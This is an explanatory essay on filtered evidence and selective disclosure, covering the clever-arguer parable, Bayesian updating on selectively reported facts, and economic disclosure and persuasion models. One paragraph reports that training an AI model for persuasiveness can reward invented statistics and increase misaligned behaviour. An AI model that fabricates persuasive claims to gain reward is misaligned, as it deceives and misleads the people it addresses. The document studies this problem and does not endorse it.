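# Filtered evidence, clever arguers and arguments selected for persuasiveness

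## The clever arguer and the problem of filtered evidence

Filtered evidence is evidence that reaches a listener because someone or something selected it for favouring a conclusion. A defence lawyer's closing speech and most advertisements consist of it. Every statement in the speech may be true. The problem is that the lawyer left out other evidence, and the jury doesn't know how much. The filter is the procedure that determines which facts the listener hears. Research on filtered evidence comes from probability theory, the economics of disclosure, the psychology of persuasion and, more recently, experiments with AI systems that write persuasive text.

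### The two boxes

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Bottom Line* (2007), a short parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of AI. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one of them holds a diamond. Various signs help to indicate which one, but none is wholly reliable. Blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, for example, and perhaps no box with a diamond is ever shiny. A clever arguer invites the two owners to bid for a speech arguing that the winner's box holds the diamond, which would raise its price. The owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond, and then fills in the reasons above, which are that box B has a blue stamp, box A is shiny, and box B is lighter than box A. The arguer leaves out the signs that favour box A.

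Another person in the room, who is just curious, lists all the signs on both boxes, works out what they jointly imply, and only then writes a bottom line giving an 85% probability that box B holds the diamond.

A bystander who sees only the last line of each sheet reads nearly the same thing twice, yet only the inquirer's line is good evidence about the diamond. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs on the boxes had been different, whereas the arguer's sentence depended on the bids and would have been the same whatever the signs were. Once the last line is written, adding reasons above it can't change how often a sentence produced in that way turns out to be right. Yudkowsky allows that the arguer's sentence could still carry a little information about the diamond, by way of the owners. Perhaps owners with a good case are readier to hire an advocate, or perhaps owners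 who fear the worst about their box bid higher.

### Putting numbers on it

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before some new observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio connects them: it is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, one of several forms of the theorem set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), is a single multiplication:

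posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of boxes with a diamond have a blue stamp and 40% of empty ones do. With no other evidence, the odds that box B holds the diamond are 1:1. The listener then sees a blue stamp on box B. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%.

The same rule applies to the two bottom lines if we treat the writing of each one as the observation. Suppose there are twenty independent signs, each as reliable as the stamp. An inquirer who counts all twenty and names the box with more signs in its favour, tossing a coin if there is a tie, will name the right box about 81% of the time. Hearing "box B" from that inquirer should therefore raise a listener's probability that B has the diamond from 50% to about 81%. The hired arguer says "box B" whenever B's owner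 bids more. If the bids are unrelated to the contents, that happens half the time whether or not B has the diamond, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 50%. If owners have some idea of what their boxes contain, and the diamond's owner wins the bidding 60% of the time, the arguer's conclusion should raise the listener's probability to 60%, exactly as much as one blue stamp would.

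The arguer's reasons are harder to deal with than the conclusion, because the blue stamp really is on box B and favours it. A listener who can inspect the boxes can add up the signs and ignore the arguer. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers a listener who cannot inspect them and an arguer who may not lie but may leave things out.

Suppose box B is empty. Of the twenty signs, about twelve will point to box A and eight to box B. The arguer recites only the eight, and a listener who multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each of them arrives at about 26:1, or 96% confidence in box B. The full list would have given odds of about 1:5, or 16%. The arguer said nothing false, and each multiplication would have been right for a sign the listener had come across by chance. The listener's mistake, usually called selection neglect, was to treat eight selected signs as a fair sample.

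The strength of the arguer's speech as evidence depends on how many signs there were to choose from. Suppose the arguer has time to present twelve signs, and all twelve favor box B. If the boxes have only twenty signs between them, the arguer will be able to find twelve for B about 60% of the time when B has the diamond and about 6% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is roughly 10, which is strong evidence, though far below the 130 that a naive listener would compute. If there are two hundred signs, an arguer can virtually always find twelve for either box, so the same speech is worthless as evidence. A good case from an ordinary advocate is usually some evidence, because such advocates often cannot make a good case for a false claim. It becomes weaker evidence as the number of usable arguments grows or as the arguer gets better at finding them.

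### Whether the order of writing matters

Before the box example, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) had already criticized choosing a conclusion first and then arguing for it, which he called sham reasoning. In a passage that the Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (2024) reprints, Peirce wrote that "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be", and he expected that people who got used to this would come to see reasoning as mostly decoration. The philosopher Susan Haack (1995) thought this was already happening because research done in the service of advocacy had become so common.

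The arguer and the audience can be the same person, and neither Peirce nor Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of hired speakers. Yudkowsky's example is a driver whose brakes squeal and who looks for reasons why the car might be fine, to avoid paying for new ones. The driver's safety depends on the rule actually being followed, which is never to repair anything expensive, and the reasons found afterwards don't make the brakes any safer. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) says that a person rationalizes when something with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes them favour a conclusion and then biases how they look for and judge the justifications. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Rationalization*, explains that an inquirer reasons from evidence to a conclusion not yet known, while a rationalizer starts with the conclusion and then chooses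 evidence to support it.

*Against the Bottom Line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the obvious objection that people nearly always have the conclusion first. They reach it by intuition, look for a chain of reasoning that supports it, and then check the chain. Another participant in the discussion added that a mathematician who sets out to prove a particular theorem has also written the bottom line in advance, and that this doesn't make the proof any worse.

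The replies in that discussion improve on the parable. If reasons could still overturn a conclusion, so that the writer would drop it on finding a bad enough flaw, it was only a candidate, even if it was written first. The bias does its damage at the checking stage, when people stop as soon as their preferred conclusion is ahead and keep going while it is behind. One reader of *The Bottom Line* wrote this as a few lines of code: draw another argument from a biased sample, adjust the weights to suit, and halt when the preferred conclusion wins. Nobody can learn anything from the program's answer, because it halts with the preferred one almost every time.

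The mathematician escapes for a different reason. A false theorem has no valid proof (assuming consistent axioms), so even a partisan search cannot find one, and rivals eager to find a gap can check the steps. Few claims outside mathematics can be checked so rigorously, so the listener usually has to judge whether the speaker could have reached a different conclusion. Another reader of the parable suggested considering the speaker's record of accuracy and any incentive to favor one side, and doing a few spot checks for one-sided sampling.

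Yudkowsky also warned that "My opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument, and a convenient one for people who want to keep their current beliefs. A clever arguer can still be right. If the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime.

### Where selection acts

A hired arguer's filtering is the easiest to notice because the motive is obvious, but people who aren't paid to argue also choose what to say. In a comment on Yudkowsky's second post, the economist Robin Hanson asked what filters doctors, lawyers, parents, lovers and teachers typically apply, and so what their testimony is worth in each case. A teacher who leaves out the exceptions to keep a lesson simple is also filtering, though the effect is quite different from that of a salesman's filtering.

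Audiences can filter evidence by choosing what to pass on, even when every speaker is honest. If box B is empty and a hundred curious inquirers each examine five signs of their own, with the same reliability as before, on average one of them will find all five pointing to box B and will sincerely say so. If readers forward that report and forget the mixed ones, a newcomer hears from an honest person with five signs for B and none against. A newcomer who takes the report at face value will multiply the odds that B holds the diamond by 7.6. But a hundred inquirers will produce at least one such report 64% of the time when B is empty, and nearly always when B holds the diamond, so hearing of one should multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

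Something like this may explain an experience that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young reader, he found *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. He now cites it as an example of the best pseudohistory. Readers presumably keep recommending the best books in a genre, so a newcomer is likely to start with them, and this could happen even if Velikovsky believed every word he wrote.

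Selection can also happen inside a search or training process that keeps whatever persuades. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by strengthening behaviour that earns a reward, and a developer can reward the system for how far it moves a listener's beliefs. An invented statistic then earns as much reward as a sound argument if it is equally persuasive. Early results are mixed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a substantial rise in misaligned behaviour under a reward of this kind, while *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) found that selecting debate strategies for persuasiveness often matched or beat selecting them for correctness when the models faced new questions.

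If a speaker is honest, a listener can rule out only that the speaker chose the arguments to mislead. The arguments may have been selected for persuasiveness before they reached the speaker, as when a friend with no stake in the matter passes on Velikovsky's claims. A language model may also have no stake in the answer, but training may have discarded less convincing ways of arguing.

### Three responses

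A listener can correct for the filter by treating the speaker's choice to report a fact as the evidence, and calculating the likelihood ratio for that choice given how the speaker selects what to report. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this method with selectively reported coin flips and the Monty Hall puzzle.

A listener may instead refuse to be persuaded, which Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness. In fields where false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he doesn't change his mind when he hears a convincing argument and goes with the established experts. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies a related standard to styles of reasoning in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025): "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing."

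The remaining response is to rely on open argument, in which an opponent has a motive to supply what the first arguer left out. Courts with a prosecution and a defence work on that theory. Dutilh Novaes (2023) names John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), as a main proponent of the broader view that argument between people who truly disagree can change minds, mostly for the better.

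## Correcting for the filter

A listener who knows how a speaker chooses what to report can correct for the filter, even if the speaker is thoroughly partisan. The listener does the same calculation as for the two bottom lines, treating the speaker's choice to report a fact as the observation.

### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky illustrates the method with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. The coin lands either heads two times in three or tails two times in three, and the two possibilities are equally likely. He flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

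Each head is twice as probable from a heads-biased coin as from a tails-biased one, so a head the listener observes directly doubles the odds of a heads bias and a tail halves them. Suppose Yudkowsky decided before flipping that he would report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they showed. His choice of flips then carries no information about the coin. Three heads multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes the probability of a heads bias 8/9, or 89%.

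If his rule is instead to name every head, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Three doublings and seven halvings give odds of 1:16, a probability of 6%.

A speaker who wants the coin to look heads-biased, and has time to mention only three flips, might name three heads at random whenever there are at least three. Every set of three flips is equally likely to be named, so the numbers 4, 6 and 9 give no evidence about the bias. The listener learns only that the ten flips included at least three heads, which happens 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70.1% of the time with a tails-biased one. The likelihood ratio is 1.42, and the probability of a heads bias is 59%.

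The speaker says the same true sentence in all four cases, but small changes in the speaker's procedure can greatly change the probability. If the speaker reads through the flips in order and stops at the third head, the listener can infer that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails but knows nothing about flip 10. The probability is then 11%.

### Three hosts

The Monty Hall problem, named after a game show host, has the same structure. One of three rooms contains $100,000 and the other two are empty. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. Should the contestant switch to door 3?

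Whether switching helps depends on how likely the host was to open door 2 if the money is behind door 1, compared with how likely he was to open it if the money is behind door 3. Many people answer that switching makes no difference, because two doors remain and the money is behind one of them. They overlook the host's decision to show the empty room.

In the standard Monty Hall problem, the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick. If the contestant picks door 1 and the money is behind door 3, the host has to open door 2. If the money is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and we can assume he opens door 2 half the time. So when he opens door 2, the odds are 2:1 in favour of door 3, and the contestant should switch.

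A host who always opens door 2 would have opened it whether the money was behind door 1 or door 3. The empty room therefore only rules out door 2, leaving doors 1 and 3 with a 50% chance each. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, hoping to lure the contestant away, the money is certainly behind door 1 and the contestant should stay.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern describe the common mistake as working in too small a space of possibilities. The "naive" space lists only where the money might be, while the "sophisticated" space pairs each location with what the host might do if the money is there. Updating in the sophisticated space gives the right answer for all three hosts.

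### Why belief can rise while the arguer speaks and fall at the end

This method seems to conflict with another rule of probability. Yudkowsky calls the rule conservation of expected evidence, and derives it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* by splitting the probability of a claim H according to whether some observation E occurs:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is the listener's present belief. The right side is the average of the beliefs the listener might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each is. So nobody can expect looking to make them more confident on average. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches would pretend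 to be good. If one of these raises the probability of guilt, the other has to lower it.

An advocate arguing that a coin is biased towards heads will mention only the flips that landed heads. The listener knows in advance that every flip mentioned will support the claim. It might seem that the listener should either become more confident before the speech starts or not let any of it change their confidence.

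Suppose the speaker names the heads one at a time and stops when there are none left. The listener's probability starts at 50% and rises to 50.4% after the first head, 53% after the second and 59% after the third. Each head raises the probability because it rules out the possibility that the speaker had fewer. After the third head, the speaker has an 84% chance of naming a fourth, which would raise the probability to 69%, and a 16% chance of saying "that's all", which would reveal seven tails and lower it to 6%. The average of 69% and 6%, weighted by their chances, is 59%, the same as the listener's probability after the third head.

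So the listener can predict that their belief will probably rise slightly at the next step, while a fall is less likely but would be large. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski gives a more extreme example in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Someone who mostly believes a universal law should expect each new case to make them slightly more confident, because a counterexample is unlikely, but a counterexample would destroy the belief. Demski adds that the alternative to hearing a piece of evidence is usually hearing nothing, not hearing the opposite evidence. A speaker who never says "tails" can still be informative if they sometimes have no more heads to report.

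A speaker's silence counts against them only if they stopped for lack of material. If a fire alarm interrupts the speech after the third head, the listener should stay at 59%. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* points out that falling silent looks like admitting you have run out of arguments, so both sides of a dispute have an incentive to go on indefinitely. A listener who expects this should give less weight to the length of a speech and more to the quality of its later points.

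### When a weak argument lowers belief

Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, who offers only circumstantial evidence that points slightly towards guilt. A juror might reason that a prosecutor with a confession or a fingerprint would have produced it, and so become more inclined to acquit than before the testimony. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) shows how it can follow from correct reasoning about a speaker who wants to persuade.

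The Stick Contest is a game in which a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each can show the judge one stick. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter".

If the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick, having chosen the longest of the five, the other four sticks are all six inches or less, and their average is very unlikely to be above five inches. The stick therefore doesn't help the case for "longer", even though six is more than five. The four hidden sticks are censored, which is the statistical term for values known only to lie on one side of some limit.

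The table shows how much the choice matters, assuming every whole number of inches is equally likely for each stick. The judge starts at 47%, slightly under half because the average could be exactly five.

| Stick shown | Probability of "longer" if the stick was random | Probability of "longer" if it was the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
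| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |

An eight-inch stick would be good evidence if the contestant had picked it blindly. But the judge should expect about that length from an advocate, so it should barely change the judge's belief. A seven-inch stick is shorter than expected and should lower that belief considerably.

Barnett and colleagues ran the contest with 723 people. They first asked participants which stick a contestant would show from a set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, then had them act as judges. About two-thirds expected a contestant to show the strongest stick. When these people saw a stick only one inch past the midpoint, their average belief in the contestant's side was 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average among the other participants stayed at 50. The difference fits the theory, but the experimenters measured expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups may have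 differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were.

Demski's general advice is to estimate how convincing a case would look given the amount of selection behind it, then update on the difference between that estimate and the case actually presented. Demski previously ignored clever arguers' arguments and asked only what had caused them to hold their conclusions. That cruder policy would mean ignoring even a partisan's valid mathematical proof. It discards biased data that a model of the bias would make usable.

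How far a bad argument should lower belief depends on who makes it. In *Updating on Bad Arguments*, the blogger guive imagines being 10% confident that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent, then hearing a friend argue unconvincingly that it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that the friend is a leading expert on these animals who would have a good argument 90% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing only a bad argument from this friend should lower the probability from 10% to about 1%. If the friend is instead an amateur who would have a good argument 30% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the probability should fall only to about 9%.

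The inference also assumes that the speaker was trying to give the best argument available. People often give whichever argument comes to mind first, or the one they think a beginner will follow. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a shrewd advocate might avoid the strongest evidence to seem impartial. In economic models where listeners can safely assume the worst about anything left out, the speaker may have to disclose everything, a result called unraveling.

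### When the listener does not know the filter

These calculations all used a known procedure, but real speakers seldom say what theirs is. Zack Davis makes this point in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the speaker reported every head and no tails, a listener who thinks the flips were picked beforehand will be 89% confident of a heads bias when the right figure is 6%. More flips make the problem worse, because even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips. If people wrongly believe a reporter is impartial, the reporter could read out only those tails and convince them that the coin nearly always lands tails.

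A listener who doesn't know how the speaker chose what to report can treat the filter as one more unknown. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker picked three flips at random beforehand and reported them, named three of the heads at random, or named every head. On hearing that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads, the listener should be 57% confident of a heads bias. The listener should also be 74% confident that the speaker named three of the heads at random, because that procedure almost always leads to a report of three heads, whereas three flips picked beforehand all come up heads only about one time in six.

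This works, but the answer depends on how much the listener trusted the speaker at the start. Someone who began 90% sure that the speaker had picked the flips beforehand, and split the other 10% equally between the other two procedures, would end up at 80%. The listener can't tell from a single report whether that trust was justified.

Rough knowledge of the filter is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a Monty Hall contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2. The contestant knows that the host always opens an empty door the contestant didn't pick, but not whether the host favours one door when both of the others are empty. If q is the chance that the host opens door 2 when the money is behind door 1, the probability that the money is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is at most one half, so switching is never worse than staying.

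Asking more people also helps if their filters differ, but Davis worries about filters that everyone shares. In a toy model, a third of the facts suit a faction called the Greens, a third suit their rivals the Blues, and a third suit neither. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones faces social punishment. Honest people who stay within the limit mention different blue facts, so all of these facts reach the public, but only a third as often as the rest. Davis scores public discussion by how evenly it covers nine facts. Perfectly even coverage scores 3.17, the cautious honest people score 3.03, and Green partisans who suppress every blue fact score 2.58. Davis warns readers to be sceptical of the made-up assumptions, but the proposed remedy doesn't depend on the exact scores. People who have to filter should tell their listeners how they are doing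 it, an idea summed up in the slogan "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind".

### When face value is good enough

Working out a filter takes effort, and statisticians have an exact condition, called coarsening at random, for when a listener can skip it. To coarsen a fact is to report it less precisely, as when someone who knows the exact result of a die roll says only that it was even. The condition is that the chance of hearing a particular statement is the same in every situation in which the statement is true. If it holds, taking the statement at face value gives the right probabilities.

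In the coin example, if the speaker picked flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand, the report is equally likely for every sequence in which those three flips are heads, so the listener can take it at face value. A speaker who names three heads at random is certain to name those three if they are the only heads, but has only a 1 in 120 chance of naming them if all ten flips are heads. The report therefore favours sequences with few heads, so taking it at face value overstates the evidence for a heads bias.

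*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives another example, using a fair die. The speaker tells the listener either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. If the result is 3 or 4, both statements are true and the speaker picks one at random. After the listener hears "between 1 and 4", the right probability for 3 is 1/6, rather than the 1/4 that a listener would naturally give each of the four numbers, because when the result is 3 the speaker makes the other statement half the time.

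Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition rarely holds. It is guaranteed only when the possible statements never overlap, so that the speaker never has a choice between two true ones. When statements do overlap, it often cannot hold. In Monty Hall, if the contestant has picked door 1, taking "door 2 is empty" at face value is correct only if the host always opens door 2 when the money is behind door 1. But that host opens door 3 only when the money is behind door 2, so taking "door 3 is empty" at face value would be badly wrong, and no behaviour by the host makes face value correct for both doors.

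The condition does hold if something unconnected with the facts decides which question the speaker answers, as when a technician picks a sensor at random and reports whatever it shows. A listener can arrange this by choosing the question. If the listener asks about flip 7 and the speaker must answer truthfully, the listener can give the answer full weight, however partisan the speaker is.

A listener can't tell from the statements alone whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) that any pattern of statements is compatible with it, although the fit may require giving zero probability to things the listener thought possible. To find out whether a newspaper's reports can be taken at face value, a reader has to compare some of them with what happened.

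### Demski's objection

Demski raised a more fundamental difficulty in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). The listener in the coin example had only three procedures to consider. Demski argues that a listener's beliefs cannot all be consistent with one another if the listener allows for every procedure a computer could follow, trusts the speaker never to say anything false, and has beliefs a computer could calculate. In the worst case, to know why a speaker made one statement, the listener would need to know everything the speaker will ever say. But even when a program lists only true statements, no general method can work out in advance whether a given statement will ever appear. The problem remains even if the correct theory of the speaker is among those the listener considers.

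*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, written in reply to Demski's post, tries to supply the practical example that the post lacked. A reader gets news from two hostile camps, each with both reliable and unreliable sources. If the reader comes to believe one camp, most of its sources will look trustworthy and most of the other camp's will not. A single report could then switch the reader from one consistent picture of the world to the opposite one. Working out which report should do so can require a computation for which no fast method is known.

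Commenters on that reply were not convinced. One noted that good approximations are quick to calculate if the reader never treats anything as completely certain or impossible, and another asked for a precise definition of the network and a proof. A third pointed out that readers can often skip the newspapers and read the proposed law, court ruling or scientific paper itself.

Neither argument shows that ordinary cases are hopeless. A juror can correct for much of the filtering by considering a few kinds of prosecutor. But the real prosecutor may not be among them, and a listener who leaves out the true selection procedure can be as badly misled as the one who was 89% confident when the right figure was 6%.

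### "That argument was filtered"

Yudkowsky warns against dismissing opponents as clever arguers, and also against dismissing arguments because they were filtered. He calls "that argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it" a Fully General Counterargument, because it can be used equally well against any argument, sound or unsound.

A filter weakens a report only because the listener infers that unfavourable evidence has been left out. Yudkowsky observes that someone who gets annoyed at an argument usually knows the subject and has probably already heard the best arguments for their own side. An opponent's one-sided speech gives that person no reason to suppose that their side has further arguments they haven't heard, so the correction does not justify discounting the speech. In the coin example, a listener who already knows the other seven flips should multiply the odds by the full 8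 on learning that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads, whatever the speaker's motives. Yudkowsky does advise caution for people who are new to a question and have heard only one side.

By conservation of expected evidence, if a weak argument would have lowered a listener's belief in an opponent's claim, a strong one has to raise it, at least a little. This rules out a subtler version of the same mistake, in which the listener takes a weak argument as a sign of a weak case and a strong one as a sign merely that the opponent is clever. Everything the opponent could say would then count against the opponent, just as everything counted against the accused in Spee's witch trials.

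## What economic theory says about selective disclosure

Economists usually start with what a speaker wants and infer which facts the speaker will report. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model will cost less over its lifetime than some of the others a customer is considering. The customer doesn't know why the chart omits the rest, but does know that the salesman wants a sale.

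In these models, a sender has information and a listener makes a decision that affects them both. Economists look for an equilibrium, in which the sender reveals whatever works best for the sender given how the listener will interpret it, and the listener interprets it correctly given the sender's strategy. In equilibrium, the listener may lack information but isn't wrong on average.

### Why silence can mean the worst

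Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers don't know it, and pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every seller stays silent, buyers pay 3, the average quality. A seller with quality 5 can do better by proving it. Once those sellers speak, buyers infer that silent sellers have a quality between 1 and 4, and pay them only 2.5. Sellers with quality 4 now gain by speaking, which lowers the average among silent sellers to 2. Sellers with quality 3 speak next and the average falls to 1.5, so sellers with quality 2 speak as well. Only sellers with quality 1 stay silent, and buyers treat silence as proof of quality 1.

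Economists call this unraveling. At the start, a seller with quality 3 had no reason to disclose it, since silence also earned 3. That seller discloses only because better sellers already have, which lowers the price buyers will pay a silent seller to less than 3.

Vague statements unravel in the same way. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully says that it holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Grossman's argument applies even to a monopolist whose customers will never return, so it doesn't depend on competition or reputation. It also suggests that where disclosure costs sellers little, a law against lying makes a law requiring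 disclosure unnecessary.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that the price equals the true quality when a salesman has many pieces of data. Each seller can prove the true quality, so none accepts a price below it. Buyers are right on average, so the average price equals the average quality. A price above the true quality would therefore require another price below it, which no seller would accept.

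### How unraveling fails

The argument assumes that sellers can prove their claims at little cost and that buyers know sellers have the information. It also assumes that buyers are suspicious enough, which experimenters have tested in the laboratory.

Suppose proof costs the seller 1.2. A seller of quality 5 still discloses, because 3.8 after costs is better than the 3 from staying silent. A seller of quality 4 then does too, because 2.8 is better than 2.5. But a seller of quality 3 would keep only 1.8, less than the 2 that silent sellers now get, so disclosure stops there. At lower costs, full disclosure can still be an equilibrium. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this holds as long as no seller's cost exceeds the gain from disclosing when buyers assume the worst of silent sellers. In the five-level example, the cost can be as high as 1, the difference between neighbouring levels.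 If the differences shrink towards zero, any positive cost leaves something hidden. This happens in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), where the seller's secret is the age of a piece of data, and each further delay matters less than the one before.

Limited attention can also keep a listener from learning everything, even if they reason correctly. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer correctly infers that every other fact is no better than the worst of those presented. The Stick Contest is an example, with one fact presented out of five.

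Milgrom also pointed out that the original model makes the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has a bad forecast or no forecast.

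Suppose 20% of the sellers in the five-level example never had their product tested and can't prove that, and that their products have an average quality of 3. Tested sellers with quality 5, 4 and 3 disclose, as before. The silent group then consists of the untested sellers and the tested ones with quality 1 or 2, and its average quality is 2.08. A seller with quality 2 would lose by disclosing, so unraveling stops.

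| Sellers with no test result | Test results that stay hidden | What buyers pay a silent seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1.00 |
| 10% | quality 1 | 1.71 |
| 20% | quality 1 and 2 | 2.08 |
| 50% | quality 1 and 2 | 2.57 |

Buyers still pay the right price on average. Sellers with bad results gain at the expense of sellers who truly have no results, whose products are worth 3 on average but sell for 2.08. As the table suggests, senders in Dye's model disclose more when they are more likely to have evidence. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes Grossman's and Milgrom's result as the limiting case in which the sender is certain to have evidence.

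Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, studies a case where the listener can never rule out that the speaker has more evidence. A new hedge fund trades privately for some time before it takes outside money, then shows investors its record. The manager can't show only the good weeks, but can pretend that the record started later than it did. Jiang finds that the manager may still show some early losses. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, an empty record would look so bad that managers with only slightly poor records would do better showing everything. If a long record and a short one look equally good, the manager shows the long one, because some weaker funds haven't existed long enough to copy it.

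### When the sender can't prove anything

If sellers in the five-level example had no proof, they would all claim quality 5, and buyers would ignore them. Economists call costless, unprovable statements "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that cheap talk can still be informative if the two parties' interests are close enough, though the sender will report only a rough range.

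Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and wants the listener's estimate to be 10 too high. The listener can't trust a precise report, because the adviser would add 10. If the listener subtracted 10 to allow for this, the adviser would add more.

But the adviser can credibly say whether the number is above or below 30. On hearing "below", the listener estimates 15, and on hearing "above", 65. If the number is 20, the adviser would like an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the adviser truthfully says "below". If the number is 35, the adviser would like an estimate of 45, which is closer to 65, so the adviser truthfully says "above". An adviser who wanted the estimate to be only 2 too high could credibly distinguish five ranges, while one who wanted it to be 25 or more too high could convey nothing.

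Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, observes that most models of communication belong to one of two traditions. Senders can withhold information but can't lie in the tradition of Grossman and Milgrom, while they can say anything in that of Crawford and Sobel.

### The prosecutor's investigation

A sender may also be able to choose what evidence to generate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much a sender can gain by designing an investigation when the listener knows the design, sees the full result and updates correctly.

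In the main example in "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict the 30% who are guilty.

The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation flags all of them along with 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

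This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. The judge's probability of guilt rises to 50% for 60 defendants and falls to 0% for the other 40, so the average is still 30%. The rule fixes the judge's average belief but not how often that belief reaches the threshold for convicting. A flag raises the probability exactly to that threshold, because more certainty would not change the verdict. When the investigation clears someone, the judge becomes certain of innocence, but this does not hurt the prosecutor because the judge would have acquitted anyway.

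The investigation also doesn't improve the judge's verdicts overall. Acquitting everyone gives the right verdict for 70 defendants out of 100. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, for the same total. If the prosecutor knew that the judge would convict only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation could flag only about three innocent defendants. The judge would then convict about 33 people and get about 97 verdicts right. A listener who is known to be hard to convince gets better evidence, though this judge would have to acquit defendants who are, say, 60% likely to be guilty.

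The example depends on the prosecutor committing to a known investigation and reporting its findings in full. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is often a fair approximation. In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and they have every reason to disclose evidence that helps their own case. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. The conclusion doesn't change if the prosecutor can hide findings but can't fake them, provided that the judge knows which investigation took place. A judge who knows that a finding exists can assume the worst if the prosecutor withholds it, as buyers do when disclosure unravels.

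In Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024), the sender investigates in secret and faces limits on misreporting. If the sender can prove at least some news that is better than what the listener already believes, the listener ends up learning everything the sender found, so the sender's influence comes from choosing what not to find out. Escudé also finds that the best rules of proof for the listener let the sender prove only conclusive good news. Under such rules, the prosecutor would gain nothing from a vague investigation and would look for the truth about every defendant.

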